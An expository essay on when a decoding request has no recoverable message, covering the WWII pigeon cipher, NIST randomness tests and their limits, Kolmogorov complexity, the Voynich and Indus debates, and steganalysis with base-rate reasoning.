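# Teaching language models to recognize inputs that contain no recoverable message

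## What it means for an input to contain no recoverable message

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People now use such models to read old ciphers, often with success. A model took only hours to solve a coded order from Napoleon's wars that had gone unread for more than 200 years, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). But models also produce wrong readings. Jim Sanborn, who made Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters with four encrypted panels, complained of a surge of false solutions to the last panel, which was then still unsolved. Boing Boing (2025) quotes him as saying that the people who had used AI were "totally convinced" they had cracked it. Sometimes the right answer to a decoding request is that the input contains no recoverable message. Before researchers can train a model to give that answer, or test whether it does, they have to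 settle what would make the answer true.

Suppose a user pastes in 27 groups of five letters, beginning AOAKN HVPKD FNFJU, and asks a model to decode them. A message, here and throughout, is content that someone put into an input so that a recipient could read it. The plaintext is the message in readable form, the ciphertext is its enciphered form, and the key is the secret that turns one into the other. Four quite different things could lie behind the letters:

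1. Nobody put a message in. Someone hit the keyboard at random, or a program printed random letters. An input of this kind is noise.
2. Someone put a message in, but the letters do not determine it. This happens if the sender drew a random key as long as the message and used it only once, an arrangement known as a one-time pad. Every sentence of the right length then fits the ciphertext under some key, and the letters give no reason to prefer one sentence to another.
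3. The letters determine the message, but no available reader has the key or the computing power to find it. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. In all likelihood only one of them turns a text of this length into sensible English, so there is a single right answer. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would still need some ten trillion years to go through them all.
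4. The message can be read. Perhaps the sender only moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which is the Caesar cipher. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave several models a line shifted by 13 places and found that even the quick ones, which do no extended reasoning, could read it.

Looking at the input often does not tell these apart. Cryptiana (2026), Satoshi Tomokiyo's blog on historical ciphers, describes a puzzle from a Japanese television series that consists of one number: 110487239481514742664955700062500000. It looks like nothing much. Split into prime factors, it is 2^5 × 3^14 × 5^9 × 7^7 × 11^13 × 13^1, and the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1, taken as positions in the alphabet, spell ENIGMA. Tomokiyo remarks that AI failed at this simple task, though any factoring program does the hard part at once. (A message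 can also sit inside material that does not look like cipher at all, such as an ordinary photograph. Testing for that is called steganalysis.)

### Why the answer depends on the reader

An input contains no recoverable message if a specified reader, with specified knowledge, tools and computing power, could not read a message in it. This can be true for one reader and false for another, even when the input is the same. Whether the input contains a message at all depends only on whether somebody put content in it, so the answer is the same for every reader. An input with no message has no recoverable message, but an input with no recoverable message may still contain one that the reader can't read. It is easy to conclude that an input contains no message after establishing only that we can't read one.

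The 27 groups above are real. In 1982 David Martin found the skeleton of a carrier pigeon in the chimney of his house in Surrey, England. A red canister on the leg bone held a handwritten sheet headed "Pigeon Service", presumably from the Second World War. Thirty years later the sheet reached GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. After a few weeks GCHQ announced that nobody could decode it without the original cryptographic material. HeritageDaily's *WW2 Pigeon takes secret message to the grave* (2012) largely reproduces the statement. Wartime senders often had codebooks in which a group of four or five letters stood for a phrase relevant to one operation. They could then encrypt the groups a second time, for instance with a one-time pad. GCHQ judged the pigeon's letters consistent with this method.

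The sheet carries what looks like a signature ("Sjt W Stot"), a destination ("X02"), and the identity numbers of two pigeons. The first group of letters, AOAKN, is also the last. Two random five-letter groups match about once in twelve million tries, so the repeat was almost certainly deliberate and may have shown the recipient which key to use. GCHQ was therefore confident that the sheet contained a message, and equally confident that nobody could recover it from the sheet alone.

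That verdict holds only for readers without the codebook. The recipient at X02, with the right materials, could presumably have read the sheet easily. *Chimney carrier pigeon code stumps UK experts* (The History Blog, 2012) raises the very slim chance that a surviving veteran kept a codebook, and anyone with that book and the details of any second encryption could read the message today. Faster computers would not help if the sender used a one-time pad properly, because a search through the keys would produce every possible sentence. But GCHQ's finding that the message is "consistent with" a strong method does not prove that the sender used one, and if the sender used something simpler, the message may be recoverable after all. Nobody had recovered it by February 2026, when *A Pigeon Found Dead In A Chimney In 1982 Carried An Encrypted* (Felton, 2026) revisited the story.

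The pigeon's codebook has not been found, but in another case the missing material was. Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark from 1548 to 1589, sent King Henry III a letter in 1574 that includes a paragraph in cipher. The paragraph was on Tomokiyo's list of unsolved ciphers. According to Cryptiana, it may have been too short to solve analytically, that is, from the ciphertext alone. A short text has few of the repeated symbols that codebreakers rely on. Sergey Ryabov then found a 1578 letter from Danzay with the decipherment written in the margin, and he used it to reconstruct the cipher. The text of the 1574 letter had not changed, but a reader now had the cipher needed to read it.

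Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) reports a similar case from September 2026, involving five messages that Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, had sent in February 1944. Decades of attempts to decipher them had failed. Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, then found a message in the US Coast Guard archives that resembled one of the five. By comparing the texts, Bozbulut and several AI models worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book, and all five messages were deciphered.

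A message can sometimes be recovered using only documents that are already public. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how OpenAI's model read a message from Enigma, the German wartime cipher machine, after finding a clue in a related message on the same public web page. Effort matters too. On 1 February 2026 Tomokiyo posted a challenge in a running-key cipher, which uses a long stretch of ordinary text as its key, and said he was not convinced that such ciphers could be solved. Within a week Matthew Brown had recovered far more than the twenty consecutive words the challenge asked for. Brown was confident of getting the rest eventually but expected it to take a lot of time, so whether the whole message counts as recoverable depends on how many hours the stated reader has.

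A claim that nobody can recover a message should state who has tried to read it and when. GCHQ wavers on this in a single sentence, regretting that "we cannot yet read" the pigeon's message and praising a code "undecipherable both then and now". The word "yet" allows that someone may still find a codebook.

### Verdicts, errors and base rates

A noise verdict is a judgement that an input holds no recoverable message. It can be right even when the input is not noise. For example, a reader without the codebook who gives a noise verdict on the pigeon's message is right, as far as anyone knows. When the evidence supports neither a reading nor a noise verdict, the proper verdict is undetermined. That was probably the right verdict on Danzay's paragraph before Ryabov's find, because nobody had read it or shown that it was beyond analysis.

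A reader can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false noise verdict, which means calling an input noise when the reader could have recovered its message. The other is an invented decoding, which means presenting a reading as the message when the input does not support it.

The pigeon's message prompted a well-known invented decoding. In December 2012 Gord Young, a retired historian in Ontario, announced that he had worked out the message in 17 minutes using a First World War codebook from his family. He treated the letters largely as initials, reading HVP as "have Panzers", and arrived at a report on German positions in Normandy. Young did not insist that every word was accurate, but Archaeology's *World War II Carrier Pigeon's Message Cracked* (2012) described the riddle as solved.

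*Expert dismisses claims WWII pigeon code has been cracked* (Johnson, 2012) reports an interview in which Michael Smith, a historical adviser to the Bletchley Park museum, called the solution nonsense. Smith argued that the Germans would have known a code from the previous war, so no one would have trusted it in this one. GCHQ had by then examined hundreds of proposed solutions and found none credible. It added that nobody could prove any solution correct without the codebooks or some context. This objection goes further than Smith's, because it would apply even if Young had happened to guess what the sender wrote. His decoding would still be invented, since nothing on the sheet would support it over other solutions.

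Wrongly judging an input to be noise can leave a readable document unread, while inventing a decoding can put a false document into circulation. How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of inputs that contain a message. This rate is close to one for cipher passages in ambassadors' letters, but it could be almost anything for strings that strangers paste into a chatbot.

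The share of a checker's flags that are correct depends on the base rate b, the fraction of inputs that hold a message. For a hypothetical checker that flags every real message and 5% of noise inputs, that share is b / (b + 0.05(1 − b)). If half the inputs hold a message, about 95% of the flags are correct. If one input in a hundred does, the same checker is correct in only about 17% of its flags.

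### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the slightly longer text. This goes on until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. For an input x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

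p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

At every step, a language model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so there is always a token to pick, even when the input is meaningless. Ordinary decryption software typically returns gibberish or an error when given the wrong key, and the user can see that something has failed. A language model tends to return a sentence, because it learned its probabilities from an enormous amount of human writing, in which grammatical sentences are common and gibberish is rare. After the words "The decoded message is", the most likely continuation is something that looks like a message. The model will write "I can't recover a message from this" only if it gives those words enough probability.

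The fluency of a decoding is poor evidence that it is correct. A model can produce perfectly good English whether it has undone a Caesar shift or made something up. Better evidence has to come from a check that doesn't depend on how the text reads. In the Enigma case that Schneier quotes, the model wrote an Enigma simulator and searched for a key, and anyone can run such a key on the ciphertext to see whether the same plaintext comes out.

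After a model's initial training, developers can change which continuations it is likely to produce. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that its answers resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

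## Randomness, structure and meaning

A decoding's readability is only weak evidence that it is right, so one might test the input itself instead. If a string looks like a series of fair coin flips, perhaps nobody put a message in it. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, traces modern statistical tests for this kind of randomness to four that Kendall and Babington Smith proposed in the late 1930s.

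A fair coin tossed 100 times is as likely to give a hundred heads as any other particular string of results. Shen notes in *Randomness Tests* that none of the possible strings is more "random" than the others, yet anyone testing whether the coin is fair has to treat some of them as evidence that it is not. Testers therefore choose a property that nearly all strings have, such as a rough balance of heads and tails, and treat a string without it as suspicious.

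### From a count of ones to a p-value

The simplest such property is the balance itself. The frequency test, or monobit test, checks whether a string of zeros and ones holds about as many of each. It comes first in a collection of 15 tests, known as SP 800-22, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, work the test through on these 100 bits:

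11001001000011111101101010100010001000010110100011
00001000110100110001001100011001100010100010111000

The string has 42 ones and 58 zeros. Counting each one as +1 and each zero as −1 gives a sum of −16. For a fair coin, the sum after n flips typically lands within about √n of zero, so the next step drops the sign and divides by √100, which gives 1.6. The last step converts 1.6 into a probability, using the bell curve that such sums follow when n is large:

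P = erfc(1.6 / √2) = 0.1096

Here erfc, the complementary error function, gives the share of the bell curve that lies at least that far from the middle on either side. The result is the p-value: the probability that a fair coin would produce a string at least as lopsided as this one. About 11% of fair strings would. (The bell curve is only an approximation at this length. Counting the possible strings exactly gives 13%.)

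The tester also needs a cutoff, usually written α. Rukhin and colleagues use 0.01 in their examples, so a string fails if its p-value is below that. A 100-bit string fails if it has 37 or fewer ones, or 63 or more. The string in their worked example has 42 ones, so they accept it as random.

But these are the first 100 binary digits of pi, as a comparison with OEIS's *Expansion of Pi in base 2 (or, binary expansion of Pi)* confirms. They are not random, since a program of a few lines prints the same digits every time. The monobit test could hardly show this, because it only counts the ones. It also misses far simpler patterns. Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator* gives the example of 010101…, which has as many zeros as ones and would get the best possible score.

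A randomness test can fail a string that really did come from a fair coin, and the tester controls how often this happens by choosing α. It can also pass a string that came from something else. Rukhin and colleagues call the probability of this second error β and point out that it has no fixed value, since a string can be non-random in infinitely many ways and each has its own β. Someone who calls an input noise because it passed a test therefore risks the second error, and nobody can work out how likely that error is without knowing what sort of structure might be there.

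SP 800-22 incorrectly states that a string with a p-value of at least 0.01 "would be considered to be random with a confidence of 99%". The 99% is the share of random strings that pass the test, whereas the chance that a passing string is random also depends on the base rate. If half the strings in a pile are noise and the other half are not noise but also pass 99% of the time, a string that passes has a 50% chance of being noise.

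### Fifteen tests instead of one

The other tests in the suite detect patterns that a count of ones misses. The runs test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same digit, so it detects 010101…. A string of 100 alternating bits contains 100 runs, while 100 fair coin flips would give about 50. A spectral test detects periodic repetition. Two template tests check whether particular short patterns appear too often or too rarely. Maurer's universal test goes through the string block by block and measures how long ago each block last appeared. If blocks recur sooner than they would in a random string, the string is repetitive and software could compress it.

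Rukhin and colleagues also report results for the first million binary digits of pi, which pass every test listed. The lowest p-value is 0.0102, on the spectral test, just above the cutoff of 0.01.

Truly random strings often fail at least one test. Each test is designed to fail about 1% of them, so if the 15 tests were independent, a random string would have a 14% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.99^15). Several of the tests consist of many subtests, and in one study NIST counted 161 in all. If those were independent, the chance would be about 80%. They are not perfectly independent, but the same study found little overlap among them, so the true figure is probably close. A checker that labelled an input "structured" after any failure would therefore mislabel most random strings.

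NIST's remedy is to test many strings from the same source. If a tester runs 1,000 strings through one test at the 1% level, at least 98.06% of them should pass, and a lower share is evidence against the source. This suits an engineer who can generate as much output as needed, but someone with a mysterious message usually has only one string, often a short one. The wartime pigeon message has 27 groups totaling 135 letters, or about 635 bits at 4.7 bits a letter. Saarinen says the suite's typical input is a million bits, and Maurer's test with its largest blocks needs more than a billion.

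### The case against the suite

Saarinen, a cryptographer then at the security company PQShield, wanted NIST to withdraw SP 800-22. Saarinen argued that engineers treat passing its tests as proof of security, when very weak generators can pass. The best evidence Saarinen gives is the document's own appendix, which describes nine "reference generators" that are all insecure by modern standards, though many of them pass the tests.

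Some of the flaws the suite misses are surprisingly crude. One generator squares a number, divides by a fixed 512-bit prime, and outputs the whole remainder as its next 512 bits. It then squares that remainder to produce the next block, so anyone who sees one block can compute the next. The remainders are also always smaller than the prime, which is only about 60% of the largest 512-bit number, so the leading bit of each block should be zero about 84% of the time. The suite does not seem to detect this bias, perhaps because it affects only one bit in 512. Another generator works by cubing, and one of its bytes repeats unchanged every 1,024 bytes. Saarinen says purely statistical tests should detect this, but the suite misses it too.

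Unpredictable data can also fail the suite, even though the output of a predictable formula can pass it. Saarinen expects good physical sources of randomness, such as electronic noise, to fail because their output is rarely perfectly even. Engineers can still use these sources by modeling how uneven they are and then processing the output to even it out.

Other critics have found problems in the details. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *More Powerful and Reliable Second-level Statistical Randomness Tests for NIST SP 800-22*, showed that some of the checks across many strings assume the wrong distribution, so a sequence can pass despite having the flaw the test is meant to find. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, list imprecise constants, faulty worked examples and bugs in the official code. These errors are fixable, but fixing them would not answer Saarinen's objection, which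 concerns what a pass could mean even if the software were perfect.

NIST partly agreed, and in April 2022 it decided to revise the document rather than withdraw it (NIST 2022). Its first listed aim was to clarify the suite's purpose, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". It also planned to consider support for shorter sequences. NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project*, last updated in May 2026, shows no step after the 2022 decision, and NIST's *News & Updates* for late June to 22 October 2026 announces drafts of several other documents but not this one. NIST still offers the 2010 edition for download, with code it last corrected in 2014.

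The decision concerns generators, but the reason for it also applies to the separate question of whether a string hides a message. Rukhin and colleagues had already written in 2010 that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the actual attempt to break a system.

### Why a pass cannot show that an input is noise

The argument has five steps:

1. A fair coin seldom produces a string that fails a given test badly. A bad failure is therefore good evidence that the string has some structure.
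2. Designers of modern ciphers aim for ciphertext that no feasible computation can tell from coin flips without the key.
3. Every test in SP 800-22 is a feasible computation.
4. So ciphertext from a good cipher passes these tests about as often as coin flips do.
5. An outcome that is equally likely on two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. A pass therefore leaves the odds between "well-encrypted message" and "noise" where they were before the test.

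Most of the weight rests on step 2. Cryptographers call the property computational indistinguishability. Take any program D that runs in a feasible time, reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. The ciphertext is indistinguishable from random data if, for every such D, the difference

| Pr[D(ciphertext) = 1] − Pr[D(random string) = 1] |

is too small to matter. For standard ciphers this rests on decades of failed attacks and not on a proof, so somebody could in principle find a D that works. But that would be a break of the cipher, and it is very unlikely that a handful of general-purpose tests amounts to one. Saarinen notes that the output of standard cryptographic algorithms passes the NIST tests even when the algorithm starts from no secret at all, and so offers no security.

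For the one-time pad there is a proof. Each ciphertext letter is equally likely to be any letter, whatever the message says. The ciphertext then has exactly the same distribution as random letters, and no test of any kind can separate them, however much computing power is available. If the pigeon's sender used a pad, a randomness test on the enciphered groups could not tell a report from Normandy from a sergeant typing at random. (GCHQ's confidence that the sheet held a message rested on other clues.)

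Passing randomness tests is evidence against some explanations. A Caesar shift changes the letters of an English text but keeps their uneven frequencies, so a long shifted text fails badly. Many old hand ciphers leave similar traces, which programs can use to guess the type of cipher. A long string that passes is therefore probably not a simple substitution. A checker could report that these tests found no weak cipher, but that is a much narrower claim than saying the string contains no message.

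### Patterns that no test is looking for

A natural reply is that 15 tests are too few. With enough of them, one might hope to rule out every pattern and not just the ones somebody thought of. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program prints them. A string is patternless, in this sense, if no program much shorter than the string itself will do. (K depends slightly on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which stops mattering for long strings.)

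Nearly all strings are patternless. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No program can certify that a particular long string is incompressible. Suppose a certifier never made a mistake and could confirm, for at least some strings, that their complexity exceeds a million bits, meaning that no program of a million bits or fewer can print them. A second program could then run the certifier on all strings in order and print the first one it certifies. This second program would consist of the certifier and a few lines of instructions, perhaps 100,000 bits in all, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the certifier cannot exist. The same argument rules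 out any certifier for complexities well above the certifier's own length.

Trying all the short programs doesn't help, because some of them run forever and no general method can tell a program that will never stop from one that will stop eventually.

The proof shows only that the absence of a pattern can't be proved for long strings. A short program that prints a string is still enough to prove that the string has a pattern, and anyone can check the program by running it.

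Even a perfect certifier would not settle whether an input holds a message, because being patternless and holding no message are different properties. An English text of a million characters, stored at eight bits each and encrypted with a 128-bit key, becomes a ciphertext of eight million bits that looks random to every practical test. But a program of about two million bits or less could print that ciphertext by storing the English in compressed form, at less than two bits a character, together with the key and the cipher's instructions. The ciphertext therefore has a great deal of structure that nobody can find without the key. A one-time-pad ciphertext, in contrast, is almost certainly patternless in the full mathematical sense, yet its recipient can read it.

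### Language models as compressors and judges

A language model can serve as a very general detector of structure because predicting and compressing are nearly the same task. If a model gives the next symbol a probability p, a standard technique called arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol that the model expected with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one it gave a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore produce a shorter file.

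In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the data it compressed, so the method is not a practical way to save disk space. But they show that a model can pick up regularities in kinds of data it was hardly trained on. Such a model might well detect structure that the NIST tests miss. Running it is still a feasible computation, though, and no feasible computation should be able to tell good ciphertext from random data.

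*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) comes closer to Kolmogorov's definition. It gives a model a sequence and asks for a short program that prints it. The score depends on whether the program is correct and how much shorter it is than the data. This rules out false positives. A model can write persuasively about a pattern that isn't there, but running its program shows whether it prints the sequence. At publication, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both strong models of 2024, struggled with audio, text and DNA, and also with sequences that simple programs had generated. Training on generated sequences improved results on more of the same, but the improvement transferred poorly to real data. Models have improved enormously since, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. The scoring rule is still useful because the length of any correct program is an upper limit on the sequence's complexity, though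 a model's failure to find a short program doesn't show that none exists.

Researchers can also ask a model whether a sequence looks random, or have it produce one. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-generation models strings of simulated coin flips. When a pattern repeated for long enough, the models switched quite abruptly from random-looking output to repeating the pattern. In *How Random Is Random?*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models to simulate coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias tested, in exaggerated form.

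The best-known human bias is to switch between heads and tails too often and to avoid long runs. A judge with this bias will see patterns in real coin flips, since a run of six or more turns up in about 80% of strings of 100 flips (the digits of pi above contain six ones in a row). The same judge would tend to accept the over-mixed strings that people make up. A current model with access to a computer can run statistical tests instead of relying on its impressions. But the tests have limits, and a model that concludes a string is noise because it passed all 15 makes the mistake that Saarinen complains of.

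### Structure that may carry no message

Text that badly fails a randomness test has structure, but it may not contain a message. The digits of pi have structure and no message. So does the text produced by a person hitting a keyboard, because fingers favour some keys and sequences of keys over others. It is harder to tell whether there is a message when the structure resembles that of language, and two long-running disputes are about this question.

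The Indus civilization flourished in what is now Pakistan and north-west India between about 2600 and 1900 BC. It left thousands of short inscriptions, mostly on seals, averaging about five signs each. Nobody can read them, but scholars long assumed that the signs were a writing system, until Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004), in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis*, argued that they were closer to emblems or religious symbols and did not encode speech.

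Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, answered with statistics. They measured conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next sign remains once the present one is known:

H(Y | X) = − Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x)

Here p(x, y) is the share of neighbouring pairs that consist of sign x followed by sign y, and p(y | x) is the probability of y after x. In the string 010101… the next digit is certain, so the conditional entropy is 0. For a fair coin it is 1 bit. Languages fall in between because grammar and spelling restrict which signs can follow a given sign without determining the next one. The Indus signs also fell in between, close to languages such as Sumerian and Old Tamil. DNA and protein sequences had higher conditional entropy, and a Fortran computer program had lower.

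Sproat (2010), in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices of the General Science Journals*, objected to the comparison. Two of the non-linguistic systems compared were artificial data sets that Rao and colleagues had constructed, one with signs in completely free order and the other with signs in almost fixed order. Almost any real system will fall between these extremes. A loaded coin that comes up heads 90% of the time has a conditional entropy of 0.47 bits, near the middle of the possible range, although its flips have no order or grammar.

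Rao and colleagues replied that the entropy result was one piece of evidence which, together with others, made it more probable that the Indus inscriptions were writing, and that they had never offered it as proof. This is a fair argument, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often non-linguistic symbols score in the same range. Sproat (2014), in *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems*, tested this on real examples, including totem poles, Pictish carved stones and weather-forecast icons. Conditional entropy did not reliably separate them from writing. A measure of how signs repeat within a text did better, and it classified the Indus inscriptions as non-linguistic. Rao and colleagues disputed this analysis too. Texts of about five signs may be too short for any statistic to show whether they are writing.

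The Voynich manuscript, now at Yale, is an illustrated book of some 240 pages on vellum that radiocarbon dating places between 1404 and 1438. Its roughly 38,000 words are in a script that appears nowhere else, and no proposed reading has won general acceptance. The text resembles language in some ways. Its word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare, and Montemurro and Zanette (2013), in *Keywords and Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript*, found that certain words cluster in certain sections, much as topic words do in an ordinary book. But each character is much easier to predict from the one before than in European languages, and near-copies of the same word often appear close together.

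Timm and Schinner (2020), in *A Possible Generating Algorithm of the Voynich Manuscript*, attribute these oddities to copying. They hypothesize that the scribe made up new words by slightly altering words already on the page. They wrote a program that does this, and its output shares many of the manuscript's statistical features, including Zipf's law. Copying would also explain the clustering by section, since words copied from nearby resemble their neighbours whether or not there is a topic. If the scribe worked this way, the manuscript contains no message despite its structure.

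*Gibberish after All?* (Gaskell and Bowern, 2022) compared the Voynich manuscript with meaningful writing and with meaningless text written by volunteers, and found it statistically similar to the volunteers' gibberish. People who invent text are poor random generators because they repeat themselves and reuse what they have just written, which leaves a good deal of structure. The manuscript's orderly appearance is therefore not an argument that it has meaning, since nonsense can look like this too. The finding is weaker as an argument against meaning, partly because the volunteers' samples were very short next to a book that must have taken months to write, and partly because text that resembles gibberish may also resemble something else.

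*The Naibbe Cipher* (Greshko, 2025) presents a cipher designed to be workable by hand for a fifteenth-century scribe and to turn ordinary Latin or Italian into text like that of the Voynich manuscript. The scribe replaces single letters and pairs of letters with whole Voynich-like words, using dice and playing cards to make the choices along the way. The ciphertext reproduces many of the manuscript's statistical properties at once, including the unusual predictability of its characters, and someone with the cipher's tables can recover the original text. Greshko does not claim that the manuscript's scribe used this cipher, only that the manuscript could still be a ciphertext.

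A copying procedure that encodes no message and a cipher that encodes a complete one can produce text with many of the same statistics. Neither model matches the manuscript in every respect, and a closer match from either would make that explanation more likely. But the usual measurements, such as Zipf's law and character entropy, are no longer enough to tell which explanation is right. A reading that others could check would show that the manuscript contains a message. It is harder to say what would show that it contains none, other than a record of how the scribe worked.

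## Testing ordinary-looking material for hidden messages

Steganalysis tests whether an ordinary-looking picture, recording or paragraph contains a hidden message, whereas codebreaking is the attempt to read a ciphertext. People sometimes hide messages in photographs because, unlike the Voynich manuscript, a holiday photograph doesn't look as if it might contain something to decipher. An investigator can detect a message without reading any of it, and often can't read it, because senders tend to encrypt what they hide.

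The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden, Eve, reads every letter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which Eve blocks the exchange and punishes the prisoners if anything looks suspicious. An openly encrypted letter is therefore useless to them, however strong the cipher. Eve doesn't need to know the plan, only to tell innocent letters from those that hide a message. She can make a mistake by stopping an innocent letter (a false alarm) or by letting a hidden message through (a miss). A miss is also a false noise verdict if Eve could have recovered the message.

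### A limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, worked out how well Eve could do even with unlimited computing power. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent letters, and P_S the distribution of letters with a message hidden in them. Their relative entropy measures how far apart they are:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

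The sum runs over all possible letters x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin defines security by this number, and a smaller value means the prisoners are safer.

Now let α be Eve's false-alarm rate and β her miss rate. Cachin's bound is

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(P_C ‖ P_S)

The left side is also a relative entropy, between Eve's verdicts on innocent letters and her verdicts on letters with hidden messages. The bound holds because Eve works out each verdict from the letter, and no calculation on the letters can make the two kinds easier to tell apart.

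Suppose the relative entropy is 0.1 bits. If Eve never raises a false alarm, the bound reduces to β ≥ 2^(−0.1), so she misses at least 93% of the hidden messages. If she accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent letters, she can catch at most about 10% of the messages. If the relative entropy is zero, the left side of the bound must also be zero, which happens only when α = 1 − β. Eve then flags innocent letters exactly as often as letters with hidden messages, so her test is no better than guessing.

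These figures are for a single letter. Relative entropies add up over independent letters, so a hundred letters at 0.1 bits each come to ten bits. At ten bits, the bound no longer rules out that Eve, judging the whole batch together, could miss only one batch in a thousand without ever raising a false alarm.

In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined secrecy against wardens with limited computing power as computational indistinguishability between innocent letters and letters that carry messages. They proved that systems with this property exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist.

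In practice, Eve may still be able to detect a hidden message. To reach zero, Alice has to match the distribution of ordinary letters exactly, and nobody can write down that distribution, let alone the one for holiday photographs. Real hiding programs usually distort something. But Eve doesn't know the distribution either, so she can mistake an unusual innocent item for one that contains a message.

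### A search of two million pictures

Around 2001, newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. The articles offered no verifiable evidence, so Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, searched for such messages themselves. They wrote a program that downloaded more than two million JPEG pictures linked to eBay auctions.

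A second program, Stegdetect, tested each picture for traces of three popular hiding programs (JSteg, JPHide and an early version of OutGuess). A JPEG file stores a picture as a list of whole numbers. In an untouched photograph, neighbouring values often occur with different frequencies. Hiding encrypted data with these programs tends to even out those frequencies, so Stegdetect measured how even they were. A third program, Stegbreak, then tried to open the flagged pictures by guessing passwords from a dictionary. It ran on about 60 computers, which together tried about 200,000 words a second against JPHide.

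Provos and Honeyman first calibrated Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera. It raised no false alarms, but it missed about 2% of the messages hidden with JSteg, 15% to 60% of those hidden with JPHide, and about 60% of those hidden with OutGuess.

On eBay it flagged about 17,000 pictures, slightly under 1% of the total. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share as over 1%, which doesn't quite fit.) About 15,000 of these seemed to contain JPHide messages, and Stegbreak worked through all of them. Provos and Honeyman also added tracer pictures, which held messages with known passwords, to check that the computers were working properly. Stegbreak opened the tracers but found no genuine messages. They later searched another million pictures from Usenet discussion groups and again found none.

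They suggest that hardly anyone was using steganography on the internet, that people were using programs Stegdetect couldn't detect, or that every user had chosen a strong password. They consider the first explanation most likely, because some users of any popular program will choose weak passwords. They cite a study in which dictionary guessing broke nearly 25% of passwords.

As a rough calculation, suppose 30 of the two million pictures had contained a JPHide message. Even at the worst miss rate from the calibration, Stegdetect would have flagged about 12 of them. If a quarter of the passwords were weak, about three of those messages should have opened, and the chance of opening none would have been about 4%. So if these rates apply to eBay pictures, the collection probably held fewer than 30 JPHide messages, or less than one per 67,000 pictures. They may not apply, because the eBay pictures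 were of lower quality than the calibration photographs and short messages are harder to detect.

The search is much weaker evidence about other programs. Stegbreak could not determine whether the roughly 2,000 pictures flagged for OutGuess contained messages, because with a large dictionary it found passwords that seemed to work for every picture. The tests also could not detect messages hidden with the latest version of OutGuess.

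The failed password search is also weak evidence that any single flagged picture was empty. If three-quarters of passwords resist guessing, the search would fail on three out of four pictures that did contain a message. The small number of pictures that held messages to begin with is a better reason to think that a particular flagged picture was empty.

### Rare messages and false alarms

Suppose one item in 10,000 holds a message, and a detector flags 99% of those items and 1% of the others. Out of a million items:

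| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No message | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged items, about 1%, contain a message. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Provos and Honeyman make the same point about their own detector, and for this reason they accept a high miss rate to keep false alarms down.

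When messages are rare, high accuracy on the items a detector calls empty is weak evidence that the detector is good. Only one in nearly a million of the items this detector calls empty holds a message, a far lower error rate than for the items it flags. But a person who called every item empty without running any test would already be right 9,999 times in 10,000.

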